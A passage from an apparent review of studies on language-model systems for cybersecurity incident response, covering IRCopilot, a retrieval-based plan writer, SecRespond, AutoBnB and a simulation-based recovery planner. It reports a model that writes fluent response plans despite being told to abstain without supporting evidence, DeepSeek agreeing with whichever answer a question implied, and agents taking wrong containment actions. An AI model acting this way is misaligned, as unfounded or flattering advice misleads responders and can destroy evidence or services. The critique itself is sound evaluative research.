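The any-of-five rule is generous. If a system solves a machine with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it solves the machine at least once in five runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A system with a one-in-five chance of success per run would therefore pass about 67% of the time. At two in five, the rate IRCopilot achieved on an exercise about a Linux backdoor, a system would pass about 92% of the time.

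The developers defend the rule by comparing the five runs to several security specialists working separately on the same incident, only one of whom needs to succeed. But someone has to identify the successful run. A training platform can do this by checking the answers. In a real incident, a SOC with five conflicting accounts of a break-in would need a person to investigate the differences, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save. Damage from five attempts at a response can also accumulate, because nobody can reset a live server between attempts.

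More attempts wouldn't have helped much, because IRCopilot usually either could do an exercise or couldn't. It failed all five runs on seven exercises, which account for 35 of its 57 failed runs, and succeeded in 84% of runs on the other 28. The seven included the XuanJi exercise on MySQL logs, apparently the one in tao0845's walkthrough, and TryHackMe's "Squid Game", which requires decoding malicious scripts disguised inside Office documents. The developers attribute the Squid Game failure to the limits of the models themselves, which better organisation of the work could not overcome.

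The study also appears to include all twelve benchmark machines among its 35, since each matches by name or by cost to the cent. IRCopilot succeeded in 43 of 60 runs (72%) on those twelve and in 75 of 115 (65%) on the 23 new machines, 18 of which it solved at least once. The two groups differ in their mix of difficulties, but the modest gap is reassuring, because IRCopilot should have done much worse on the new machines if it had merely learned the quirks of the benchmark.

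A good benchmark result also did not mean that IRCopilot would complete an exercise every time. On a TryHackMe machine called Tardigrade, it completed 15 sub-tasks in the benchmark whether it used GPT-4o or o1, but it completed the exercise in three of the five repeated runs.

The developers give different results for XuanJi in their text and their table. In the text, IRCopilot solves three of six medium machines and two of four hard ones, while in the table it solves four and three. The total of 28 machines is based on the table. Using the figures in the text would lower it to 26.

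The last group of tests used five computers that real attackers had compromised and that XuanJi had published after private data had been removed. Each computer had three to six tasks. IRCopilot succeeded in 18 of 25 runs (72%), at least twice on each computer but all five times on only one. These tests are better evidence than a purpose-built exercise because nobody designed the intrusions to be solvable. Still, someone had already worked out the answers and written the tasks, and the intruder was no longer there to react.

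### Which parts of the system mattered

To see what each role contributed, the developers removed one at a time and repeated the benchmark with GPT-4o:

| Version | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full IRCopilot | 128 |
| Without the Reflector | 110 (see below) |
| GPT-4o alone | 94 |
| Without the Generator | 90 |
| Without the Analyst | 62 |
| Without the Planner | 55 |

The developers give the result without the Reflector as "85.94% (90/128)", but 90 out of 128 is 70.31%, the figure they give for the version without the Generator. The correct count is almost certainly 110, which is 85.94% of 128 and fits their statement that this version still did slightly better than GPT-4o alone.

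Without the Planner or the Analyst, IRCopilot did far worse than GPT-4o in a plain chat. The developers take this as a sign of how important the two roles are, but it could equally mean that the remaining roles can't function when one is missing. The experiment doesn't show whether IRCopilot needs four separate sessions. A better test would be to give GPT-4o the tree and all the instructions in a single session. If it came close to 128, most of the benefit would come from the written plan, and an organisation could get that benefit with a much simpler system.

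The Reflector accounted for 18 sub-tasks, if 110 is correct. That is a useful gain, but the Reflector is the same model as the roles it checks and can share their gaps in knowledge. A second session of the same model can detect a command that contradicts the plan, but it is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made itself. In one Windows exercise, the task was to find when the intruder read a stored cryptographic key. The plain models and IRCopilot both looked for event codes 4656 and 4663, which record access to files in general. The right code was 5058, which records operations on key files.

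This matters because the developers intended the Reflector partly for users who lack the expertise to spot a bad decision. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026), a survey of tools for police officers who arrive first at a cybercrime, shows why such users could need a reliable check. Sleeba C and Nath asked DeepSeek in five different wordings whether to shut down a computer with suspected ransomware. Three answers favoured shutting it down and two opposed it. Sleeba C and Nath consider an immediate shutdown wrong because it can destroy encryption keys and other evidence held in memory. An officer who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer depended on the wording. IRCopilot's developers did not test the system with inexperienced users, so there is no evidence yet that the Reflector protects them.

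### The expert at the keyboard

A security expert typed every command in the benchmark. The developers told the expert to follow the model's instructions and add no insights or decisions of their own, a sensible way to keep human skill out of the scores. IRCopilot's benchmark runs used the same settings as the plain models' runs.

As a result, the study didn't test human review. In a working SOC, a reviewer might have stopped some of the mistakes, such as the incomplete search for hidden accounts. A tired or inexperienced reviewer might also have rejected good commands or approved bad ones. The expert in the study was not allowed to make such decisions, so an organisation cannot use the scores to predict how IRCopilot and an analyst would perform together.

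The study didn't test unattended operation either. The Generator often offers several ways to do a task, and for graphical programs it describes what to look for instead of giving a command. Someone has to choose, click, notice when a command has stalled, and decide which output to copy back. Even an expert who tries to add nothing will do some of this sensibly out of habit. A program connected directly to the machine would have to do it all explicitly and might do worse. Sleeba C and Nath rate the benchmark as one of the better ones for incident response, but they too note that it depends on a person or an automated system to carry out the model's instructions.

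The developers also used a person to protect private data. They recommend running IRCopilot on a separate, isolated machine and having the victim organisation's own staff pass information back and forth, so that the model never has direct access to private data. This is a reasonable precaution, but staff have to notice sensitive data in the output as well as run the commands, and the response can go no faster than they can copy and paste.

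IRCopilot's scores also leave out collateral damage. A run that answers every question counts as a success even if it overwrote evidence or stopped a legitimate service. Sleeba C and Nath criticize security benchmarks in general for this, because a single command naming the wrong disk partition could permanently destroy evidence and yet count the same as any other mistake in an accuracy score. Later work suggests that the omission is serious. *OpenSec* (2026) counts wrong containment actions by models that can act directly in a simulated incident. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%, although both identified the real threat whenever they acted.

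### Newer models and later tests

The models in the IRCopilot study date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. No independent group appears to have rerun the study, and no later version of IRCopilot seems to use newer models. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) repeats the finding that IRCopilot beats general-purpose models but does not test it again. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared their own response system with three others, but not with IRCopilot.

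Rerunning the benchmark today would also be less informative than running it was in 2025. The developers compared each exercise's publication date with each model's training cutoff. Ten of the twelve exercises were newer than GPT-4o's training data, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain its results, but all twelve were older than DeepSeek-V3's cutoff. A model from 2026 could probably have learned from public walkthroughs of many of these exercises, so a perfect score might reflect memory as much as skill.

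Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, ran a more recent test of similar work, *SecRespond*. They attacked ten cloud servers and saved a copy of each disk. They gave the copies to 23 models working as agents, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The agents ran commands themselves but couldn't change the saved disks. They had to report what had happened and write a plan for repairing each server, but nobody carried out the plans.

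The main difference from IRCopilot's exercises is that the agents had no list of questions to show them what to find. Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions could trigger an alert, and the rest left only traces on the disk. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average, with 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning how to fix them. It refused to work on one of the ten servers, so its average covers the other nine. It was also one of the three graders, which may have raised its score slightly. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

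These scores are not directly comparable with IRCopilot's 128 out of 130, because the tasks, the grading and the models all differ. But the new task was probably much harder, since models from 2026 would otherwise be unlikely to do so much worse than GPT-4o with a set of prompts. The most likely reason is that the agents had no list of questions to answer. They found the problems that the alerts pointed to and rarely searched the rest of the disk. On average they scored 75.4% for finding malicious files, processes and addresses, but only 58.8% for finding the mechanisms that let an intruder survive a reboot or a clean-up. A conventional scan scored 2.1% on those mechanisms, so the agents would still have helped an analyst considerably.

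All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, scoring 70.7% on finding problems and 36.0% on planning repairs. Most of the lost points came from incomplete plans rather than wrong ones. Agents typically recommended killing the malicious process and deleting its file, but left out replacing the stolen passwords, blocking the outgoing connection, or checking that the legitimate service still worked.

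## Response plans built from threat intelligence and graded by readers

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested often wrote incomplete repair plans, possibly in part because they lacked information about how the same attackers had behaved elsewhere. A model given this information might also identify which passwords to replace and which connections to block. Threat intelligence reports contain such information, but no analyst has time to search thousands of them for every alert. *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (Tellache, Amara Korba and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the relevant passages and writes a response plan from them. Three language models and one security expert graded the results.

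### From an alert to a plan

The system comes from Oodrive, a French cloud company, and the University of La Rochelle. It takes one SIEM alert at a time:

1. A parser extracts possible indicators of compromise from the alert: domain names, internet addresses, links and file hashes.
2. The program looks up each indicator in VirusTotal, a service that collects security tools' verdicts on files and addresses. The results can include past malicious activity, location and a reputation score.
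3. A language model expands the alert into a longer description of an incident, including what VirusTotal returned.
4. The program compares this description with fragments of published reports on espionage and criminal groups, and retrieves the most similar ones.
5. GPT-4o receives the alert, the VirusTotal results and the fragments. It explains the likely attack, names any matching report and proposes a response.

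To add a new report, the company only has to split it into fragments and store them, which takes much less computation than retraining a model.

The third step is there because a raw alert is mostly codes and addresses and has little in common with the prose of a report. However, the template for the expanded alert assumes an attack. It includes the words "suggest malicious activity" and a "Threat Hypothesis" that links the alert to a known group's campaigns, so a false positive could enter the search already described as an attack.

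For the search itself, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, A and B, point in the same direction:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The bottom is the product of the lengths of the two lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose an alert about password theft has the embedding (3, 4, 0), a report fragment about password theft has (4, 3, 0), and a fragment about a denial-of-service attack has (0, 3, 4). Each list has length 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The first fragment scores (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96 and the second scores (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.48, so the program would retrieve the first.

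A high score means that two texts cover similar subjects, which is weak evidence that the same attacker is responsible. A report about an unrelated group that also steals passwords could score just as high. Tellache and colleagues mention no minimum score, and without one the search always returns the closest fragment, so even an alert caused by a faulty backup job will retrieve something about intruders.

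### The grades

Tellache and colleagues ran the system on 100 alerts chosen at random from those Oodrive's SIEM raised between 10 August and 8 September 2024. They produced ten more by staging attacks on isolated Windows and Linux machines. Each of the ten covers a single step, such as reading Linux's password file or sending a folder of collected files to the attacker, and the system never had to piece together a whole intrusion.

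Three openly available models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B) graded the output from 1 to 5 on three criteria. One security expert from the company graded the output for the simulated alerts but not for the real ones. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the three models' average grades.

| Criterion | What the model judges received | Real alerts, models | Simulated alerts, models | Simulated alerts, expert |
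|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance: does the plan address the alert? | Alert and plan | 4.26–4.97 | 4.80–5.00 | 4.2 |
| Context relevance: does the retrieved material suit the alert? | Alert and retrieved material | 3.15–3.62 | 4.00–4.55 | 4.1 |
| Groundedness: does the retrieved material support the plan? | Plan and retrieved material | 4.19–4.53 | 4.55–4.80 | 4.1 |

Tellache and colleagues conclude that the expert's grades validate the model judges. The averages are fairly close, but the models graded more generously. Each model gave full marks for answer relevance to at least 80% of the simulated plans it graded, while the expert gave full marks to two of the ten. The study also doesn't compare the grades plan by plan, and two graders can have the same average while disagreeing about every plan.

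That comparison matters because Tellache and colleagues intend to use the judges to filter out inaccurate responses. A filter has to give bad plans low grades, but these judges gave hardly any low grades. On the real alerts, the two larger models never graded a plan below 4 for answer relevance or below 3 for groundedness. The system may have written no bad plans for those alerts, but the expert didn't check those plans.

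The grading also has smaller problems. The instructions for grading context relevance refer to "the response", which the judge doesn't receive. This may be one reason Llama 3.1 70B gave full marks on that criterion for 40% of the real alerts, while Mistral Large did so for only 7%. Mistral Large's percentages for groundedness fit a total of 81 alerts, so about a fifth of the plans seem to have no groundedness grade from that model.

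Tellache and colleagues also suggest that VirusTotal and the reports complement each other, because the combined material scored higher than either source alone. This was true for two of the three judges on the real alerts. But all three rated the report fragments alone higher than the combination on the simulated alerts, probably because VirusTotal has little information about addresses inside an isolated test network.

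### Plans with nothing behind them

Context relevance was lower on the real alerts partly because some of them were false positives. In other cases, VirusTotal didn't recognise the indicators or no report matched. The system still wrote a coherent plan, even though its prompt included the instruction "do not give an answer" if the context didn't support one. Tellache and colleagues acknowledge that the plan was not based on the retrieved material.

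For a SOC, where most alerts may be false, this is the study's most important result. If every alert comes with a fluent plan, an analyst can't treat a plan as a sign that something is wrong. Tellache and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 alerts were false or how often the system declined to answer. The share of false alerts for which it recommended doing nothing would have been more useful than any of the averages.

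The groundedness scores stayed above 4 and so didn't reveal the problem, although a plan that isn't based on the retrieved material should fail that criterion. This is probably because much response advice is generic. "Isolate the machine, reset the password and watch for further activity" contradicts nothing in a threat report, so a judge looking for invented facts will find none. Answer relevance doesn't reveal the problem either, because if an alert wrongly reports malware on an accountant's laptop, a plan to isolate the laptop is still fully relevant to the alert.

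A more reliable design would enforce the rule outside the model. If VirusTotal recognised none of the indicators and no fragment reached a minimum similarity, the program could skip the last step and pass the alert to an analyst, marked "no intelligence found". It shouldn't close the alert, because a new attack would also have no matching report.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are evidence only about the text. Tellache and colleagues also didn't test the system without retrieval, so the high scores for answer relevance may come entirely from GPT-4o's general knowledge. The plans it wrote after failed searches suggest that much of the quality comes from that knowledge. A simple, direct test would be to have GPT-4o write two plans for each alert, one with the retrieved material and one without, and have several experts compare them without knowing which is which.

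### When a model's grade is worth having

Other security researchers use models as judges too. *CyberRAG* (2025) describes a system that classifies and explains attacks. GPT-4 graded the explanations from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and correct terminology. It had not written any of them, which removes one source of bias, but it could still be lenient or miss technical errors.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, shows that a model judge and people can give similar average scores without agreeing closely on individual answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the assistant's average score for groundedness was 1.632 from people and 1.667 from the model judge, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) For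 correctness, the judge gave higher scores than people did, and kappa fell to 0.14.

Judges can also do worse on machine-written text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of humanitarian situation reports, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed well with human labels on reports by professionals (kappa 0.76) but much less on machine-written ones (0.47). A SOC that tested its judge on its analysts' old plans could therefore overestimate how well the judge would grade a model's plans.

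Wang and colleagues report the best results for model judges in incident response. A security expert who had not seen the judges' scores graded ten agents' attempts at each of 60 sampled checkpoints. The expert's and judges' grades had a correlation of 0.96 and a kappa of 0.94, with the judges slightly stricter. They also found little sign that judges favoured models from their own developer.

The checklist is probably the main reason for the difference. The experts' checkpoints listed what a good report must contain, so the judge only had to check whether each item was there. The judges in Tellache and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what made a response good. Such a checklist works well for a benchmark, but nobody can write one for an alert that has just arrived.

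Without a checklist, a judge may also have trouble ranking faults by importance. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) tested models as reviewers of SOC reports. The best method gave detailed feedback but was worse than human experts at prioritising the most critical issues. In the ransomware case, a reviewer could make many sensible comments on a plan but barely mention that it wipes the disk before copying it.

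### Does retrieval improve the response?

The evidence on retrieval is mixed. *IRCopilot* (2025) reports dropping it after disappointing results but gives no figures. Hammar and colleagues found a modest gain: with retrieval, their planner's average fell from 14.68 recovery steps to 13.46, and its share of failed recoveries fell from 4.13% to 3.00%. The step counts varied by about 1.1 between repeated runs, nearly as much as the gain itself, but retrieval helped on both measures in all four data sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the model's specialised training had a far larger effect, raising the average to 25.68 steps.

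These two results don't necessarily conflict. The planner looked up the indicators and vulnerabilities involved in each incident, and these lookups can supply facts newer than the model's training data. In IRCopilot's exercises, most of the answers were on the compromised machine, so outside documents could add little.

The largest reported gains come from Backdoors & Breaches, a card game that security teams use for training. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, Liu (2024) had teams of GPT-4o agents play it in a system called AutoBnB. One agent, the incident captain, sets up four hidden attack cards that describe how the intruder got in, spread, communicated or stole data, and stayed in. Each turn, five defenders agree on an investigative procedure, such as a review of firewall logs, and roll a 20-sided die. Some procedures add 3 to the roll. If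 the total is 11 or more, the procedure succeeds and reveals a card it can detect. The defenders win if they reveal all four cards within ten turns.

Liu and Anwar (2025), in *AutoBnB-RAG*, added retrieval. After a failed roll, the captain searches a collection of documents and shares the results with the team. They tried two collections, one of 125 web pages, more than half of them from Wikipedia, and one of 100 fictional news stories written by a language model. Adding up the results for all the team structures gives these totals:

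| Version | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, no retrieval | 120 | 79 (66%) |
| Liu and Anwar, no retrieval | 240 | 65 (27%) |
| Liu and Anwar, web pages | 240 | 105 (44%) |
| Liu and Anwar, fictional stories | 240 | 129 (54%) |

The gain in the later study is too large to be luck, but it may have little to do with threat intelligence. The captain can see the hidden cards and writes the search queries, so its queries can give away the answer. In one game, based on a real attack on the clothing company The North Face, the hidden first card was credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other sites). After a failed attempt, the search "surfaced evidence of credential stuffing", and the team revealed that card on its next turn. A general document about credential stuffing isn't evidence that it happened in this game, so the useful hint may have been the captain's choice of search terms.

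The fictional stories have another advantage because the model wrote them from the game's own cards, and they describe which procedures uncovered which attacks. Liu and Anwar used different combinations of cards for the stories and the games, but a team can still learn from a story which procedure detects a given attack. Knowing those pairings is most of the skill in the game, and a real SOC has no collection of stories written by the intrusion's designer to learn them from.

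The baseline is also hard to explain. The same model won far more often without retrieval in 2024 than it did with retrieval in 2025. The later version had 46 attack cards instead of 32, left out the random events and used a different randomness setting, but Liu and Anwar don't discuss the drop. *AgentBnB* (2025), which describes a teaching version for human players, adds to the confusion by giving AutoBnB's success rate as "up to 36%".

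Dice rolls add more noise, because under the later rules a team that always chose a suitable procedure would still lose about 17% of its games, or 3% if every roll had the bonus. The published games are also scored inconsistently. A roll of 10 with a bonus of 3 counts as a failure in one game and a success in another. With only 20 or 30 games for each team structure, the rankings of the teams mean little, and generalists under a leader tied for the best result in 2024 but had the worst baseline in 2025.

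Even a perfect win rate would be little evidence of skill at incident response, because the defenders win by identifying the attack and don't have to remove the intruder or keep any service running. Liu's review of 12 lost games is more informative than the win rates. Several teams kept choosing the procedures with a dice bonus and neglected others, such as user behaviour analysis, that would have revealed the remaining cards.

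### Advice in the first hour

Sleeba C and Nath argue that retrieval is currently the most practical form of AI support for police officers who arrive first at a cybercrime, because it needs less infrastructure than an agent and lets officers ask questions in ordinary language. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a survey of other people's systems, including those by Tellache and colleagues and by Liu and Anwar. They didn't test a retrieval system themselves.

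Their small experiment asking DeepSeek about shutting down a computer hit by ransomware used no retrieval. Two of the five questions differed only in whether they asked if it was "safe" or "unsafe" to turn the computer off immediately. DeepSeek answered yes to both. It seems to have agreed with whatever the question implied, which is a serious fault in a tool for people who don't know the answer.

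Retrieval might not fix this, because published guidance also conflicts. Sleeba C and Nath note that some official advice is to shut down the computer immediately to stop ransomware from spreading, while other advice is to disconnect it from the network first. A similarity search could return either, and a plan based on either would deserve full marks for groundedness, even if following it destroyed the encryption keys in the computer's memory.

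Sleeba C and Nath suggest, among other remedies, asking the same question in several wordings and taking the majority answer. This would have failed in their own example, where the majority answer was wrong. A majority vote reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not.

An expert reading a plan can catch many faults, such as a wrong address, a missing password reset or a disk wiped too early. Other faults depend on facts that aren't in the text. A grader who has only the alert, the plan and a few report fragments can't tell whether shutting down a computer will erase the only copy of a key from its memory, or whether the payroll depends on a server the plan would isolate.

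## Mathematical guarantees and simulated recovery

Some faults in a plan only show up when someone works out what each step would do to the network. A planner can look for them by having a model simulate the rest of the recovery before it recommends the next step. Hammar and colleagues built such a planner around a small language model, proved two results about when it avoids useless actions, and compared it with much larger models on recorded attacks. The proofs depend on conditions that current models are unlikely to meet, and the experiments counted the steps in each plan without measuring how long recovery would take on a real network.

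### Training a small model to respond

The planner uses DeepSeek-R1-14B, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek-R1. An organisation can run the small model on its own machines and keep its logs in-house. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of the task. In some examples the model is given a description of an incident and has to produce the next action, while in others it is given a description of an action and has to state how far the recovery has progressed.

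The training set is described as covering 68,000 incidents, but only 500 examples came from attacks that the researchers staged on a test network of 64 machines. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 wrote the rest by imitating those 500, so the small model learned incident response largely from two of the models it was later compared with.

Hammar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the style of the training answers. Before fine-tuning, the model already chose the right type of action, such as containment or eviction, with an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines missed and wrong answers into one figure, and 1 is perfect.) Fine-tuning raised that score to 0.97, and it raised the share of actions that matched the reference answer from 16% to 89%. The 500 test incidents were held back from the same mostly synthetic dataset used for fine-tuning, so the 89% is weak evidence of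 how the model would do on a real company's incident.

### Choosing the shortest predicted recovery

The planner records progress through the six stages as six values, called the recovery state, which starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The theory allows fractions for partly complete stages, but the model's prompts use only true and false.

In the ransomware case, containing the attack changes the state to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and each of the plan's other five steps changes one more 0 to 1. Once responders have copied the disk, for example, the state is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

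For each step of the plan:

1. The model proposes several candidate actions, three in the main experiments.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts the new recovery state, picks a further action, predicts again, and continues until all six values are 1. It runs this simulation three times per candidate.
3. The planner averages the lengths of the simulated recoveries.
4. The planner recommends the candidate with the shortest average and takes the model's prediction as the new state.

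Suppose that responders have just copied the infected disk and three steps remain. One candidate for the next step is to wipe the disk, and its simulated recovery should take three steps. Another is to patch a Linux program that these Windows servers don't have. Its simulated recovery should take four steps, the useless patch and then the three necessary ones, so the planner rejects it.

All of this happens without any contact with the network. The plan is finished when the model predicts that the recovery is complete.

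### When the planner is certain to reject useless actions

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it makes no progress, meaning that it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. This differs from the usual meaning of the word. A false statement in the model's explanation doesn't count, while a genuine command that achieves nothing does. If J(s) is the expected remaining time from state s, and s′ is the state after the action, a hallucinated action satisfies

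J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

where E is the average over the possible outcomes.

Proposition 1 covers the case in which at least one candidate is useful. It guarantees that the planner will choose a useful one, provided that it runs enough simulations and that

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **δ** is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action achieves.
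- **η** is a limit on the model's errors in predicting the next state. For a given state and action, the error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. It lies between 0 and 2, and it must not exceed η for any state or action.
- **‖J‖** is the longest true expected recovery time from any state, and **‖J̃‖** is the longest that the model predicts. Both must be finite.

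The condition depends on the recovery times because a small error in predicting one step affects every later step of the simulation. The proof shows that the estimated recovery time for any action is wrong by at most η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1). At worst, the estimate is too long by that amount for a useful action and too short by that amount for a useless one. If the true difference between their recovery times is more than twice this maximum error, the useful action still has the shorter estimate.

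This condition is very strict. Suppose both recovery times are 13 steps, close to the planner's average in the experiments, and every useful action saves one step. Then η must be below 1 / (2 × 13 × 14), or about 0.0027. If copying a disk works 99% of the time and the model predicts that it always works, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, about seven times the limit. One such prediction, for any state and any action, voids the guarantee. The realistic limit is probably lower, about 0.0011, because J describes recovery without the planner's help, which took about 21 steps in the experiments.

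A related study, *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, gives some idea of how accurate the model's predictions are. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same kind on 50,000 examples from the same dataset, and it predicted all six values correctly in 98% of 17,600 test cases. Even a model that gives the true next state a probability of 98% has an error of 0.04, about fifteen times the limit of 0.0027. The 98% is also an average, while the proposition depends on the worst case.

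The planner can still work well when the condition fails. For example, if the model overestimates every recovery by two steps, the ranking of the candidates doesn't change. But the proof then no longer applies, and only experiments can support the planner. Hammar and colleagues provide a procedure for estimating δ and η from past incidents, but they report no values for their own model. The procedure would tend to underestimate η, because the worst error may not have occurred in any past incident.

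### When every candidate is useless

Comparing candidates can't help if all of them are useless. If each candidate has the same probability h of being useless, independently of the others, then all N candidates are useless with probability h^N. Proposition 2 is about measuring h. Someone samples L actions from the model, checks each one, and finds that a fraction h̄ are useless. Then

P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

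This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. Hammar and colleagues used 30 samples and a confidence of 99%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives a margin of ε = √(ln 100 / 60), or about 0.28. With three candidates, the results are as follows:

| Useless actions in a sample of 30 | Upper limit on h | Upper limit on the chance that all three candidates are useless |
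|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 10.9% |

Even after a sample with no errors, the risk could be as high as 2.1% at each step, or about 12% over a six-step plan. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require checking about 920 actions. Adding candidates is easier, and using ten lowers the limit in the last row from 10.9% to about 0.06%. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, unless the organisation has enough processors to simulate them in parallel.

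However, h^N is only right if h is the same for every incident. Suppose h averages 0.20, but is 0.05 in half of all incidents and 0.35 in the other half. The chance that all three candidates are useless is then about 2.2%, nearly three times the 0.8% that the formula gives. In the extreme case, a model's candidates could all be useless in a fifth of incidents and all be useful in the rest. Its average h would still be 0.20, but proposing more candidates would not reduce the 20% chance that all of them are useless. IRCopilot showed a similar pattern, failing all five runs on seven of its 35 exercises.

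The measured rates suggest that something like this may be happening. They stayed below the theoretical limit, but Hammar and colleagues note in the preprint that the rate fell roughly linearly with the number of candidates, while the limit fell exponentially. They attribute this to running only three simulations per candidate and concede that the conditions of Proposition 1 are "not fully satisfied". In the final version, running ten simulations did lower the rate. But variation between incidents would also slow the decline, and running more simulations would not fix that.

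### Harm that the planner doesn't count

Taken literally, the definition of a hallucinated action covers only actions that leave the expected recovery time unchanged, so it excludes actions that lengthen it. Proposition 1 also assumes that every action outside the definition shortens recovery, so it does not account for harmful actions such as a restart that activates dormant malware. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) avoids this problem by counting any action that fails to shorten the expected recovery time as hallucinated, and the proof of Proposition 1 still works with this wider definition.

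Collateral damage is a harder problem because the experiments score plans only on time. A plan that takes the payroll server offline for a day scores as well as one that leaves it running, if both have the same number of steps and responders consider none of them superfluous. Hammar and colleagues point out that an organisation could also score plans on other factors, such as lost availability. It would first have to estimate these losses for each server, which is much of the difficulty. The model's prompt includes an instruction to minimise disruption, but the planner has no separate way to check the result.

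The planner can also miss destroyed evidence. In the ransomware case, a plan that wipes the disk before copying it has the same six steps as the correct plan, in a different order. The planner can prefer the correct order only if the model predicts that copying a wiped disk preserves nothing. In the recovery state, a 0 for preservation can mean either that nobody has copied the evidence yet or that it no longer exists. If it no longer exists, the state can never reach six ones and the true recovery time is infinite, which breaks another condition of Proposition 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which responders most need to avoid. The model will probably get the order right in most cases, but mainly because its prompt lists preservation before eradication.

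The planner also has no independent check on the simulations, because the same model proposes the actions and predicts their effects. If an intruder has stolen three passwords and the model wrongly predicts that resetting one is enough, every simulation will end too early. Choosing the action with the shortest predicted recovery makes this worse, because it favours actions whose effects the model overestimates.

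### Results on recorded attacks

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false positives. The incidents were controlled attacks, including malware infections, denial-of-service attacks and multi-stage intrusions. The datasets contain no response plans, so the researchers wrote the reference plans by hand, according to their follow-up. Each action counts as one unit of time, or two if it includes superfluous steps.

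| System | Recovery time in units | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 13.46 | 3.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |
| Planner without simulated recoveries | 20.87 | 7.75% |
| Planner without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.64% |

The researchers report that the planner's recovery times were up to 22% shorter than those of the large models. The 22% figure is the difference from o3, and the difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest competitor, is 17%. The planner also had fewer failed recoveries than Gemini, but the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On one of the four datasets, o3 was slightly faster than the planner, with 12.71 units against 12.78.

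The fine-tuned model's performance is still impressive for its size, but its lead depends on simulated recoveries, because without them it took longer than all three large models. The large models apparently had no planner to run such simulations, so the obvious next experiment would be to give Gemini 2.5 Pro the same one. If it then did better than the small model, the remaining reasons to choose the small one would be cost and privacy.

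In two network simulators, the planner did about as well as PPO, the reinforcement learning method that needed fresh training for each incident.

The preprint by Hammar and colleagues also reports a third measure, the percentage of ineffective actions, which is 8.40% for the planner and 11.12% for Gemini. In all 35 rows of their results, the recovery time is between 4.6 and 5.5 higher than this percentage. There is no obvious reason why a time and a percentage should differ by a near-constant amount. One explanation is that the percentage column actually gives units of wasted time, and that the recovery time is this figure plus about five useful actions. That would fit with Gao and colleagues, who used the same four datasets and say that most of the action sequences are short, typically five actions.

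If this explanation is right, more than half of the planner's 13.46 units were wasted. If the percentages are instead correct as labelled, only about one action in twelve was ineffective, and it is hard to explain why the planner took about 13 units for incidents that typically take five actions.

The planner's failure rate of 0.44% on one dataset is also puzzling, because five runs on each of the 30 incidents would produce only 150 recovery attempts, and a single failure would be 0.67%. Either the averages include more runs than that, or "failed recoveries" means something other than the share of failed runs.

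### Steps are not hours

A count of steps doesn't show how long each one takes. In a worked example, Hammar and colleagues assign one minute to assessment and containment together, 120 minutes to preservation, 25 to eviction and hardening, and 5 to restoration, for a total of 151 minutes. Copying disks takes up four-fifths of that time. Eliminating one shell command saves far less time than avoiding an unnecessary disk copy, but both would earn the same credit in the experiments.

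The count also gives little information about work that different teams do at the same time. When the WannaCry ransomware hit the UK's National Health Service in 2017, containment took about 8 hours, patching about 5 days and full restoration about a week. Because the teams did these in parallel, recovery took about one week instead of two. The theory can represent this by treating parallel work as a single action that lasts as long as its slowest part, but the experiments leave out durations.

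The planner's results are therefore weak evidence about real recovery times. Hammar and colleagues cite an average of 73 days to respond to and recover from an incident. A plan with 17% fewer steps might save a few minutes or many days, depending on which steps it removes.

The researchers also give no separate results for the five false positives, the kind of alert that a SOC may see most often.

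### Abstaining when predictions disagree

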